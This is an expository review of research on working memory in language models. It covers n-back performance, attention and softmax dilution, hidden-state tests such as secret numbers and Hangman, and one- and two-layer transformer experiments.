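The gain from practice shows that some of the fall at high n depends on how the experimenter introduces the task, but it doesn't show that the easy-to-hard order caused the gain. Before a 10-back test, the practised model had seen ten solved sequences, while the unpractised one had seen a single sequence. Ten solved 10-back sequences might have worked as well or better, but Hu and Lewis do not report that comparison.

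In the recitation version, the model had to list the current letter and the previous two, or three at 3-back, before giving its verdict. Retrieval accuracy rose considerably in all three groups, even the weakest, although that group still lagged a little at 3-back.

One likely reason is that each answer then contains the list needed for the next one. If the last list was "current: h, 1 back: t, 2 back: z" and the new letter is s, the model can move h and t along one place and drop z, without working out which letter in a long conversation is two back. The format also states the rule on every turn, so the experiment does not distinguish better understanding from easier retrieval. Hu and Lewis include it only for comparison, because people doing n-back at the usual pace would not have time to recite the last n letters.

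### Attention to the correct letter

If better models find the right letter more reliably, their attention heads might give it more weight. Hu and Lewis measured this at the moment when the model writes the retrieved letter. For each head, they averaged the weight on the correct source letter over a whole test sequence. The highest average that any head reached at 2-back was:

| Model | Highest average weight on the correct letter | Retrieval accuracy at 2-back |
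|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 39% | 9% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 72% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9% | 99% |

The two Qwen models fit the prediction, and the larger one also had a much greater share of heads with high averages. The Llama models do not fit it. Llama 3.1 70B named almost every letter correctly, yet its best head put less weight on the correct letter than the best head of the worst model in the study. Both families use the same variant of attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values, and Hu and Lewis say the difference puzzles them.

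Llama may combine small contributions from many heads, in which case the highest weight in any single head would be a poor guide to what the model retrieves. The difference between the Qwen models is also hard to interpret. Qwen 1.5 14B was mostly doing 1-back, which compares the current letter with the previous one, so its low weight on the letter two back may reflect the wrong rule more than imprecise attention. These measurements are only correlations, since Hu and Lewis did not change attention weights to see whether the answers changed.

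### Wording and other side demands

Gong's instruction was unclear, but clearer wording alone would probably not have fixed the low scores. Hu and Lewis asked models whether each letter was "the same as the letter 2 steps before it", and the low-scoring group still failed. Worked examples seem to matter more than the wording of the instruction.

In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave Qwen2.5 models only a brief instruction before the grid version of n-back, in which the model tracks the position of an X. They presented each grid as either text or an image. They measured the model's evidence for a match by how much more probability it assigned to "match" than to "non-match".

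They then checked which rule the evidence fitted best. For each distance from one to three back, they calculated how often a true match at that distance had stronger evidence than a non-match, where 50% is chance. The evidence fitted 1-back best under every instruction. Under 2-back and 3-back instructions, the percentage for the instructed rule was close to chance. This measure does not depend on the model's threshold for answering "match", so a high threshold cannot explain the result.

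With grids of 4 × 4 cells or more, the vision model had lower n-back scores with images than with text, even though it located the X in a single image about 80% of the time, more often than in a text grid. The low scores were therefore not simply due to an inability to read the images. Liang and colleagues call the result task-set drift, but their analysis pools the trials in a sequence, so the models may have followed 1-back from the start instead of drifting to it.

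Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, give a more general reason to distrust low scores from small models. (This Hu is Jennifer Hu, not Xiaoyang Hu.) They borrow the idea of task demands from research on children, who may have the ability a test is meant to measure but fail because they don't understand the question. For example, a researcher can ask a model which of two sentences is more grammatical, or can check which one the model assigns a higher probability to. Asking requires the model to understand an instruction and answer "1" or "2", which has little to do with grammar.

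Hu and Frank gave 13 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, more and less demanding tests of four abilities. The models generally scored lower on the demanding versions, and the gap tended to be wider in smaller models. The link between gap and model size was statistically reliable for grammar, word prediction and reasoning by analogy, but not for problems with a tempting wrong answer. The gap hardly changed with size in the Pythia family. In one model they followed through training, abilities appeared earlier on the less demanding tests.

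None of these tests measured working memory, but n-back makes many similar demands besides memory. The model must interpret "n steps back", use an unfamiliar answer format and keep following the rule for 24 letters. If these demands lower small models' scores more than large models' scores, ranking models by n-back score partly ranks them by how well they follow instructions.

Results from newer models also suggest that procedure matters. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave nine models ten memory tasks, including 1-back to 3-back, with a plain description of each. All nine, from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 down to Llama 3 8B, were close to perfect. The Llama result is surprising because Hu and Lewis found 14% for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B at 2-back. Differences in prompts or scoring seem more likely to explain the gap than a large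 difference in memory between the two models.

### The fall that remains

Misunderstanding explains the low group's results well and much of the middle group's, but it explains Llama 3.1 70B's much less well. At every n from 1 to 9, Llama assigned higher probability to the answers for the instructed rule than to those for any other rule from 1-back to 10-back. The probability fell evenly on both sides of the instructed n, so at 6-back the next most probable answers were those for 5-back and 7-back. Hu and Lewis take this pattern as a sign that the model truly understood the task. A model that had switched to an easier task would favour small distances instead. Yet Llama's retrieval got steadily worse as n rose.

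In October 2026, Gong removed a major cause of drift by showing the correct answer beside every earlier letter. For 15 models at six values of n (90 cases), he looked for the k-back rule whose answers best matched the model's. The best match differed from the instructed rule in only 14 cases, all of them in small models at 4-back or above. Scores still fell as n rose, with a median d′ of 2.57 at 1-back, 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 4.28 at 1-back to 1.15 at 6-back.

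Qwen2.5-7B was one of the 15 models, and Liang tested an instruction-tuned version of it. With Gong's solved sequences and correct earlier answers, the instructed rule best fitted the model's answers at 2-back and 3-back. With a bare instruction, the evidence fitted 1-back. The comparison isn't clean, because Gong used letters and Liang used grids, but it suggests that the same model can follow different rules depending on how much help the prompt includes.

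However, Gong's check compares only exact rules, such as 1-back and 2-back, and could miss that a model is following a looser one, such as "say match if this letter appeared recently". Suppose a 2-back sequence of 24 letters has 8 matches and 4 lures, all one or three back. A model with the loose rule would accept all 12 and agree with the 2-back rule on 20 of the 24 letters. It would agree with 1-back on about 16 at most, so the check would count it as following 2-back. In Gong's data, models accepted a median of 79% of the nearest lures at 2-back, roughly as such a model would. But a model might make the same errors if it knew the exact rule and could not use a letter's position well enough to apply it, and verdicts alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

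## The view that text left in the context window cannot test working memory

A model doing n-back doesn't have to remember letters as a person does, because every letter stays in its context window, where the model can look back at it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, argue that this makes n-back the wrong test. In their view, the model's score reflects the context window and does not measure working memory directly. If they are right, an n-back score, whether high or low, is not evidence of how good a model's working memory is.

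### What a person and a model can reach

| | Person doing n-back | Language model doing n-back |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier letters | disappear from the screen | stay in the text, with a key and a value in every layer |
| Between letters | new letters interfere with old ones, so the person rehearses | the stored keys and values do not change |
| Looking up a letter | the person retrieves it from memory | each attention head compares its query with all earlier positions at once |
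| Time to think | a few seconds | a fixed number of layers for each token |
| Notes | the experimenter forbids them | possible if the prompt lets the model write |

The closest human equivalent to the model is a person who can see the whole list, and being able to see it makes a large difference to people. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2001 experiment by Oberauer and others, in which adults found the same chains of arithmetic much harder when the numbers came from a memorised list instead of the screen.

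The comparison with letters left on a screen is imperfect, though, because a transformer doesn't process the letters again and can use only their cached keys and values. A letter in the context is somewhere between a letter on a screen and a letter in memory. Nothing erases it, but the model has to retrieve it from internal vectors.

Reading every position at once also doesn't let the model compute an unlimited number of steps in sequence. Suppose a task needs 100 steps, each depending on the result of the last. A model with 32 layers cannot do them one after another in a single pass, so it has to combine some of them. Cached vectors from earlier positions do not raise this limit, because a layer can read only what the layers below it computed at those positions.

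Writing out reasoning lengthens a model's computation, because each new token starts another pass through the network. But *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that choosing one word discards whatever else the model's internal vector represented, such as several plausible next steps. The same paper describes a method called Coconut, which feeds the vector itself back into the model instead of a word. Even so, ordinary written reasoning works much like pencil and paper. A person who is allowed to write down the last three letters doesn't need to remember them, and reciting recent letters helped models with n-back, probably for a similar reason.

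A long context window is therefore no evidence of a large working memory. A longer window makes more text available to the model, as a bigger desk lets a person lay out more pages, but a bigger desk doesn't help anyone do mental arithmetic. In one of Hou's tests, the prompt listed 100 short changes to three people's scores and asked for one person's final score. Only 3 of 360 answers were right, even though such a prompt takes up about a thousand tokens, a small part of a modern context window.

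### A number between one and ten

Huang and colleagues wanted to test whether models can keep and use information that appears nowhere in the text, an ability they call latent state persistence. In their simplest experiment, they asked the model to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without saying it. After a standard reply confirming that it had done so, they asked whether the number was, for example, 4. They put each of the ten possible questions to 17 models, in 200 separate conversations per question.

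If a subject has one number in mind and answers honestly, the rates of "yes" across the ten questions must add up to 1. For example, a person who picks 7 in half of the games and 3 in the other half will say yes to "Is it 7?" half the time, yes to "Is it 3?" half the time, and no to everything else. In symbols, where x is the hidden number:

Σᵢ P(yes to i) = Σᵢ P(x = i) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models the total was below 0.05, which means that they said no to almost every number. The other six were:

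| Model | Sum of "yes" rates |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.465 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |

When models did answer "yes", they mostly did so for 7, which people also often choose. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models had no number in mind and were judging how likely a guess was to be right. "No" is the safe answer because a guess between 1 and 10 is usually wrong.

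The totals close to 1 seem to be a coincidence, at least for GPT-4o. Its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3, 2.025 for 1 to 9, and 0.08 for 1 to 20. Even a total of exactly 1 would not prove much, because a model that always answers yes to 7 and no to every other number would get that total, and it may just be biased towards 7.

### Sixty objects and four numbers

The next experiment was a version of Twenty Questions with up to 250 questions. The model had to think of an object and then say, for instance, whether it was heavier than an elephant or longer than a pencil. Huang and colleagues had ranked 60 objects by volume, length, weight, density or hardness, and they ended each game when no object fitted all the answers. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and completed 27 games.

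Huang and colleagues reason that a player with an object in mind only has to compare each question with that object, while a player without one has to keep each new answer consistent with all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on. To check this, they gave GPT-4o some help.

| Help given to GPT-4o | Games completed without contradiction |
|---|---|
| None | 27 of 200 |
| The rankings of the objects | 6 of 200 |
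| The chosen object, restated at each question | 42 of 200 |
| Both | 55 of 200 |

They say the improvement with both kinds of help confirms that the main difficulty is keeping the object in mind. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 games when it had both kinds of help and so had nothing to keep in mind. The missing object can therefore explain only a modest share of the failures. Ordinary mistakes may explain more, because the game is so long. A player who answers 99% of questions correctly would answer 250 questions without a mistake in only 8% of games, although not every mistake leads to a contradiction.

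The third experiment used a magician's number trick. The model thinks of four numbers and rearranges them in its head, following instructions such as these:

| Instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Think of four numbers | 3 8 5 1 |
| Repeat them | 3 8 5 1 3 8 5 1 |
| Move the first two to the end | 5 1 3 8 5 1 3 8 |
| Put the first three somewhere in the middle | 8 5 5 1 3 1 3 8 |
| Set the first one aside | 5 5 1 3 1 3 8 (and 8 aside) |
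| Put the first one somewhere in the middle | 5 1 5 3 1 3 8 |
| Remove the first two | 5 3 1 3 8 |
| Move the first one to the end, seven times | 1 3 8 5 3 |
| Remove the second one and move the first to the end, four times | 8 |

The last number matches the one set aside, whatever the starting numbers. At the end the model names both, and Huang and colleagues count a success if they are equal. Without written reasoning, the best model, Llama 3.1 405B, succeeded in 39 of 150 trials, and most models succeeded in fewer than ten. Prompts to think step by step raised DeepSeek-V3 from 4 successes to 48 and Qwen2.5 7B from 8 to 49. Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, ranged from 54 successes for o4-mini to all 150 for DeepSeek-R1.

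Huang and colleagues call written reasoning an "architectural bypass" because it puts the four numbers into the text, so the model doesn't have to hold them silently. This description is fair, but low scores without written reasoning are hard to interpret, because the trick requires both a hidden starting point and a long silent calculation, and a model could fail at either. Successes are also ambiguous, because a model that names 7 twice passes without rearranging anything. About two-thirds of the successes of o1-mini and o4-mini involved the number 7.

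### A secret word in Hangman

In Hangman, one player chooses a secret word and the other guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that no model can host this game properly if it reads only the public conversation.

Suppose the word in a game of hangman so far is blank, a, blank, e, and both "cake" and "game" fit everything the host has said. The player guesses m. A host who chose "game" must say yes, and a host who chose "cake" must say no. But if the reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, then the chance of a yes is also the same, so the host cannot always be right in both.

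The proof assumes that either word could be the secret. A host that chose "cake" in every game would be consistent without any private memory, and the player couldn't tell for much of the game. So the argument rules out a secret that varies between games while the public text stays the same, but not a fixed habit such as always picking 7.

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models as hosts. After four turns they split the conversation into separate copies. In one they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the clues, testing five candidates in all. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed, reject the other candidates, and not have given the secret away earlier. In a second game the model played a patient with a hidden illness. Each figure below comes from 50 games.

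| Game and memory | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, public text only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Hangman, all private reasoning kept | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Hangman, short private note | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Patient, public text only | 2% | 26% | 12% | 14% |
| Patient, all private reasoning kept | 66% | 54% | 16% | 82% |
| Patient, short private note | 70% | 96% | 18% | 56% |

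After each turn, the model rewrote a private note of a few lines, and the software added it to the next prompt. The notes were typically shorter than 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning. Qwen3 32B did badly as a patient even with a note, and without one it often revealed the illness in the public conversation.

Four existing memory systems, which save and search earlier parts of a conversation, never scored above 14% in Hangman. One of them raised GPT-OSS 120B from 26% to 50% in the patient game, so Baldelli and colleagues slightly overstate when they write that such systems perform no better than a plain model. The systems mostly retrieved public material, such as the rules and earlier guesses, which does not contain the secret.

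Commercial chatbots failed in the same way in November 2025. Gemini 3 displays a summary of its private reasoning, which showed that it had picked "galaxy". On the next turn, the model said that the word had no A, and its reasoning now referred to "jungle".

None of this suggests a small capacity. Gemini did choose a word, and one word is well within anybody's working memory. But standard chat software deletes private reasoning between turns, so the word was gone when the next guess arrived. The private note fixes this by putting the word back into the text the model reads, so a model that passes with a note is again using its context window. Hangman therefore shows that some tasks need a private store, but it does little to explain why n-back scores fall as n rises.

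### Choosing a secret and holding one

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) objects that the number game tests whether a model has chosen a number, not whether it can hold one. A model's internal vectors depend only on the text it has processed, and randomness enters when the software picks a token. Every conversation in the number game is the same up to the final question, so the model is in the same state each time and cannot be holding a different number in each conversation.

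Shkolnikov tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He showed them ten numbered options, asked them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. He then added a line to the prompt that named a secret choice, such as option 8. The models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%, and when he asked for the value that number stood for, both got it right in all 160 cases. In another version, the software randomly picked an option using the model's own probabilities and added it to the text. The models then stuck to that option about 99% of the time.

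These results show that a model can stay consistent with a secret once it has one. They don't address Huang and colleagues' main point, because the secret was written in the prompt, where the model could look it up. The experiment separates choosing a secret from holding it, but Huang and colleagues don't count this kind of holding as a test of working memory.

A better reply is that models carry unwritten information forward, because the cached keys and values can reflect much more than the token at their position. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) cites evidence that Claude plans a rhyme word before it finishes the line, and that a single internal vector can be enough to predict several later tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a way to list the words that an internal vector makes a model more likely to produce, now or later. When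 the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that the model still conversed normally when researchers stopped it from using such representations, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

However, models are far from reliable at holding information without writing it down. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to think about a particular word while writing an unrelated sentence. All the models represented the word more strongly than usual, but in some, including Claude Opus 4.1, the signal had faded to its normal level by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote. The instruction also contained the word, so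 the models were holding something already in the text.

A standard transformer can therefore hold hidden state, but this is hard to test because everything it can hold silently follows from text it has already read. While that text remains in the context window, the model can in principle compute the same thing again. Suppose a model reads 17 and 26, silently adds them, and later answers a question about the total. It may have kept 43 in its cached vectors, or it may have added 17 and 26 again. If the text does not determine a number, as in the number game, the model cannot be holding one that varies from game to game.

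Questions and answers alone cannot fully distinguish a model that has kept the sum of 17 and 26 from one that returns to the numbers in its context to compute it. An experimenter would have to intervene inside the model, for example by blocking attention to both numbers once the model has read past them and checking whether it can still use their sum.

### Holding a total or working it out again

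The same ambiguity affects Hou's experiments on running totals. The test states three people's starting scores, lists gains, losses and transfers, and asks for one person's final score. In one example, Leo starts with 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, loses 2 and then loses 3, so the answer is 12. The prompt tells the model that it cannot refer back to the starting scores, but the whole list stays in the context.

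A person who hears the changes one at a time has to keep a running total. A model can do that, or it can find 15, +2, −2 and −3 in the text when it reaches the question and add them up then. Hou and colleagues accept that final answers cannot show which method a model uses. They cite work by Tang and colleagues (2026), who examined and altered the internal activity of three open models during a task about the contents of boxes. Those models gathered the relevant information when they reached the question and did not update the contents step by step. The boxes task involves no arithmetic, so models might handle scores differently.

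In the main test, 18 models answered 60 questions with three, five or seven changes each. They had to reply with only the number, in at most 16 tokens. They got 31.7% right, compared with 84.9% for arithmetic with a single change. Accuracy fell from 44.4% with three changes to 0.8% with 100.

Questions about earlier points in the list also do not reveal whether a model keeps a running total or works out the score only when asked. Models gave the right score 53% of the time after its first change, 36% after the second and 30% after the third. Accuracy would fall with either method, because errors accumulate in a running total, and a model that works out the score only when asked has more numbers to find and add after each change.

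Accuracy on the main questions rose to 88.0% when the prompt asked for written steps and replies could run to 512 tokens. Most of the gain came from the changed instruction. With the same token limit but the original instruction, accuracy was about 51%, counting the last number in each reply as the answer. The low scores in the main test therefore depend heavily on preventing models from writing out their steps.

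The scores also depend on whether models keep to the length limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 0 out of 60 in the main test because every reply ran over 16 tokens, but it got all 60 right when it was allowed longer replies. Across all models, 217 of the 1,080 replies hit the limit. Scores also varied widely between models, and GPT-5.2 got 56 out of 60 under the same restrictions. However, it got only 21 of 140 right on the longer lists. At 100 changes, most models' replies were properly formatted but wrong, so the length limit cannot explain those errors.

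### What visible items can still test

Whether these objections disqualify n-back depends on why human working memory is limited. If people fail because items disappear from memory, a test that leaves the items in the context window cannot reproduce the failure. But Oberauer and colleagues attribute the limit mainly to interference between items still in memory. On that theory, a system that never lost anything could have a similar limit, and a test that leaves the items visible would be a reasonable way to look for it.

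One of Hou's control tests shows how this could happen. The models had to report the score of someone whom none of the changes affected, so the correct answer was the starting number, which was in the prompt, and they had nothing to add up. Many replies ran over the length limit, but of the 235 that contained a single number, 99 were wrong. Some models may have misunderstood the task, but they probably also had difficulty picking out the right number from among the others.

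Huang and colleagues could reply that people find such a question easy when the list is in front of them, so a model that fails it has a problem people don't have. People reading a page find it easy because they can move their eyes to the right line. A model has to use attention to select the line from stored vectors, which is closer to how a person retrieves one memory among several. The resemblance is loose, and a falling score alone would not show that the same kind of interference occurs in both.

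The context-window view establishes that an n-back score is not a count of the items a model can store. It also plausibly explains why many models score near-perfectly on forward span tests, where the model only has to copy a list it can still read. It does much less to explain why n-back scores fall as n increases, since the letter three places back is as available to the model as the last one.

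## The view that the limit lies in how attention retrieves items

If every earlier letter is equally available, a language model may make errors because its attention fails to retrieve the right one. On this view, retrieval gets harder as n increases, and the model has no small store that fills up.

### Two ways for retrieval to fail

Suppose a model doing 2-back has read b, s and h, and now reads another b. It should compare the new b with s and answer "no match", but the b three back is a lure. According to the precision account, the model answers "match" because some of the attention weight that should go to s goes to the neighbouring b. According to the interference account, the model attends to s, but the vector at the current position also contains traces of other recent letters, and the trace of the first b makes "match" more likely.

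Both accounts predict errors on lures, so scores alone cannot show which is right. They disagree about what happens inside the model when it makes an error, most clearly when it misses a true match.

| On an error trial | Precision account | Interference account |
|---|---|---|
| Where attention goes | largely to the wrong position | to the right position |
| Information needed for the correct answer | blurred or missing | present, but mixed with other letters |
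| What should help most | sharper attention | removing the other letters' content |

*Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues, 2026) argues for the interference account, and Gong's tests of pretrained models also favour it. The precision account is older and comes from work on very small transformers, where researchers can calculate exactly what attention does.

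### Small transformers trained on n-back

Gong and Zhang drew on Engle's theory that control of attention, rather than storage, limits human working memory. They trained transformers from scratch only on the n-back task. Their main model had one layer with one attention head. To study attention alone, they left out the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. The model read 24 letters and classified each as a match or non-match. For each value of n, they trained 50 such models on 800 sequences and tested them on another 200.

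At the start of training, each position spread its attention weight almost evenly over the letters it could read. Over ten passes through the training data, the weight gathered on the letter n positions back, and did so faster for positions early in the sequence. Accuracy at a position rose along with the weight on that letter. The trained models did significantly worse at 3-back than at 1-back, and their accuracy kept falling as n increased to 6.

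To measure how widely attention spread, Gong and Zhang used entropy:

H = −Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. A position that puts all its weight on one letter adds nothing to the total entropy. One that splits its weight over three letters as 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 adds about 0.67, and an even split over three adds about 1.10. Total entropy rose with n as accuracy fell. Gong and Zhang suggested that this spreading of attention "might be the cause" of the capacity limit.

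The caution is justified, because they did not change the attention weights to see whether accuracy changed. A model that has learned a task less well could have more scattered attention and lower accuracy without the first causing the second. The total also includes positions that have no letter n back. At 3-back, these are the first three positions, which can together add as much as 1.8 to the total. At 1-back, only the first position has no target, and it adds nothing because it can attend only to itself.

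Gong and Zhang also trained models with two layers or with more heads. Most of these scored above 95% at every n, though their scores fell slightly as n rose. Gong and Zhang took this decline as a sign that the limit is inherent to transformers, but the high scores could equally mean that the limit is mainly a property of the smallest model.

### How rivals dilute the target's weight

The mathematical basis for the precision account is the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. Every position gets some weight, however low its score, so adding positions can leave less for the target.

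Suppose the target has score s, and K other positions have scores s₁ to s_K, each at least Δ below s. The target's share of the weight is

a = eˢ / (eˢ + Σₖ e^(sₖ))

Dividing the top and bottom by eˢ gives

a = 1 / (1 + Σₖ e^(sₖ − s))

Each of the K terms in the sum is at most e^(−Δ), so

a ≥ 1 / (1 + K·e^(−Δ))

At the last letter of a 24-letter sequence, the target has 23 rivals, including the current letter itself.

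| Rivals (K) | Gap in score (Δ) | Target's guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 5 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.13 |

A gap that is large enough for 24 letters is therefore too small for a thousand tokens. To guarantee a 90% share, the gap must be at least log(9K), which is about 5.3 for 23 rivals and 9.1 for 1,000. The required gap grows slowly, by about 0.7 each time the number of rivals doubles.

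These figures are worst cases, in which every rival scores exactly Δ below the target. Usually only a few positions come close and most score much lower. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, give the corresponding upper limit. If at least m rivals score within Δ of the target, the target's share is at most 1/(1 + m·e^(−Δ)). In n-back, the likely close rivals are the letters on either side of the target. If both score within 1 of it, the target gets at most 58% of the weight, even if all the other letters get none. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) develops a general theory of this kind by counting the positions whose scores fall within a given gap.

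In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that a model cannot avoid dilution indefinitely by making the gaps between its attention scores very large. A transformer with a fixed vocabulary has a maximum and a minimum attention score, so with enough tokens every weight shrinks towards zero. They also trained a small model to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention focused on the right item at those sizes, but spread out as they repeatedly doubled the number of items.

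They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, as it read about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.7 across all heads. A head with that gap can put up to 93% of its weight on one of 24 positions, but only about 7% on one of 4,000. However, the widest gap was 14.8, which allows over 99% even at 4,000 positions, so the average is a poor guide to what a specialised head can do.

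Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of length in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They planted a bug in a program and showed the models the same bug with between 5 and 10,000 lines of the surrounding code. The models' accuracy fell sharply as the code got longer. Longer code also contains more lines that look like possible bugs, so this drop alone does not establish dilution. They then briefly trained the models on each text, changing only how the models compute queries. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points on parts of two long-text benchmarks. The keys and values from the first reading stayed the same, so the models must have made better use of information they already had.

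Dilution explains why retrieval might get worse in longer texts. It does not by itself explain why 3-back is harder than 1-back, because K is the same in both. The last letter has 23 competing letters whatever the value of n. The precision account therefore needs a further assumption, that the target is harder to separate from its neighbours when it is further back.

### Tests in one-layer models

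Gong tested this assumption with 300 models with one attention layer, 50 for each n from 1 to 6. Average d′ fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back, which for a subject with no bias is a drop from about 91% to 86% correct. A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the decline, because he drew fresh sequences at every training step.

Gong then split each attention score into a part that depends on the two letters and a part that depends on the distance between them. A lure repeats the current letter, so it gets the same letter score as a true match, and only the distance score can separate the two. He defines the position margin as the difference between the distance scores of the target and its neighbour. With a margin of 3, a neighbour that holds the same letter as the target gets about 5% as much attention weight as the target does.

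If poor precision caused the decline, the margin should shrink as n grows, and models with smaller margins should accept more lures. Neither prediction held. The margin rose from 4.5 at 1-back to 6.7 at 5-back, then fell to 3.6 at 6-back, where a neighbour with the same letter still gets less than 3% of the target's weight. Across the 300 models, the margin had almost no correlation with false alarms on lures (−0.03) or with d′ (−0.05). The prediction about lures is not strict, because it assumes that the remaining positions compete about equally strongly on match and lure trials, but a correlation this close to zero does not support the precision account.

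These models have a different problem, which is that they cannot compare two letters directly. The output of attention is a weighted average of the letters' values. Suppose the weights are fixed, so that the current letter x adds f(x) to the evidence for a match, and the letter n back, y, adds g(y). With just the letters b and s, the model would need:

- f(b) + g(b) and f(s) + g(s) above the threshold, because these pairs match
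- f(b) + g(s) and f(s) + g(b) below the threshold, because these pairs do not

This is impossible because both lines add up to the same total, f(b) + f(s) + g(b) + g(s). The weights must therefore depend on whether the letters match, and the model can detect a match only through where it attends.

A model could do this by treating the first letter of the sequence as a default. Suppose the model is at the tenth letter. The first position and the target each score 3, the other eight positions score 0, and the target gets an extra 2 if it matches the current letter. The first position then receives about 42% of the weight when there is no match and 11% when there is one. A readout that responds to the first position's share can distinguish the two cases. This is only an illustration, and the trained models may use other methods.

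Gong confirmed the general point in 720 one-layer models, the original 300 plus variants with other widths and training settings. When he replaced their attention with a fixed mix of the current letter and the letter n back, attention located the target perfectly, but d′ was within 0.07 of zero at every n. Removing the letter scores also brought d′ near zero. Removing the distance scores left the models unable to do the task because they could no longer tell a match from any other repeat.

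In the 300 original models, d′ did correlate with how much the target's weight changed between match and non-match trials (a correlation of 0.62). Every model gave the target more weight when it matched at 1-back, but only 18% did at 6-back, and the rest gave it less. Gong and Zhang's maps of attention gathering n places back therefore show part of how the models solve the task, but not what signals a match.

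Sharper attention did not help these models much either. Dividing all the scores by 0.67 makes every gap about 1.5 times as large, which would raise the target's guaranteed share from 0.47 to 0.79 with 23 rivals and a gap of 3. But sharpening lowered d′ at 1-back to 5-back, for example from 2.70 to 2.20 at 1-back, and raised it by at most 0.06 at 6-back. The models had learned to use the weight on other positions, so removing it disrupted their method.

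Competition between positions plays some part. Gong tried sigmoid attention, which calculates each weight separately so that the weights need not add up to one, and top-k attention, which uses only the highest-scoring positions. Both raised task scores and flattened the decline. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) proposes a remedy for dilution that scales up the attention scores as the number of positions grows. Gong tried this too, but it did not flatten the decline, perhaps because the sequences are equally long at every n. The softmax thus contributes to the limit in one-layer models, but not in the way the precision account predicts.

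### Copying the letter, then comparing it

With a second layer, a transformer can find the letter first and compare it afterwards:

1. In the first layer, an attention head scores positions by distance alone. Almost all its weight goes to the position n back, whatever letter is there.
2. The head copies that letter into the current position's residual stream. The current letter stays there too.
3. The second layer compares the two letters. It can make the query from one letter and the key from the other, and get a high score only when they agree.

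For the sequence d, r, d, s, s at 2-back, the last three positions would contain:

| Position | Current letter | Letter copied from two back | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | d | d | match |
| 4 | s | r | no match |
| 5 | s | d | no match |

The last s is a lure, because the letter one back is also s. The lure does not cause an error here, because the model compares the current letter only with the copied d.

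Dilution still affects the copying step, but the copying head can ignore the letters. Training can therefore widen the gap in attention scores between the target distance and other distances without disturbing the letter comparison. With a gap of 10 and 23 competing positions, the target receives at least about 99.9% of the attention. A one-layer model, by contrast, has to use the same weights both to find the position and to signal a match.

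Gong trained two-layer models with a residual stream and several kinds of position code, which give a transformer information about the order of its tokens.

| Model | d′ from 1-back to 6-back |
|---|---|
| One layer | falls from 2.67 to 2.15 |
| Two layers, learned codes | 6.4 to 7.2 |
| Two layers, sinusoidal codes | 5.4 to 5.8 |
| Two layers, rotary codes | 4.5 to 5.9 |
| Two layers, one model for every n | 7.7 to 7.8 |
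| Two layers, ALiBi or no code | 1.3 to 1.8 |

The decline disappears in all the two-layer models with suitable position codes. Their lowest score, 4.5, corresponds to about 99% correct for an unbiased subject. The model that handled every n received a token specifying n, so a single set of weights can handle all six distances.

Learned codes give each position its own trained vector, and sinusoidal codes use a fixed pattern of waves. Rotary codes rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that their product depends on the distance between them. All three allow a head's score to peak exactly n places back. ALiBi instead subtracts a penalty that grows steadily with distance, so the letter two back gets less weight than the letter one back unless their content makes up the difference. A head therefore cannot single out the letter two back by distance, and the copying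 step fails. Models with no position code have no distance score to use.

Gong had predicted these failures only for 2-back and above, but the models also failed at 1-back. This may be because a position can attend to itself. ALiBi does not penalise the current letter, so even the letter one back is not the nearest.

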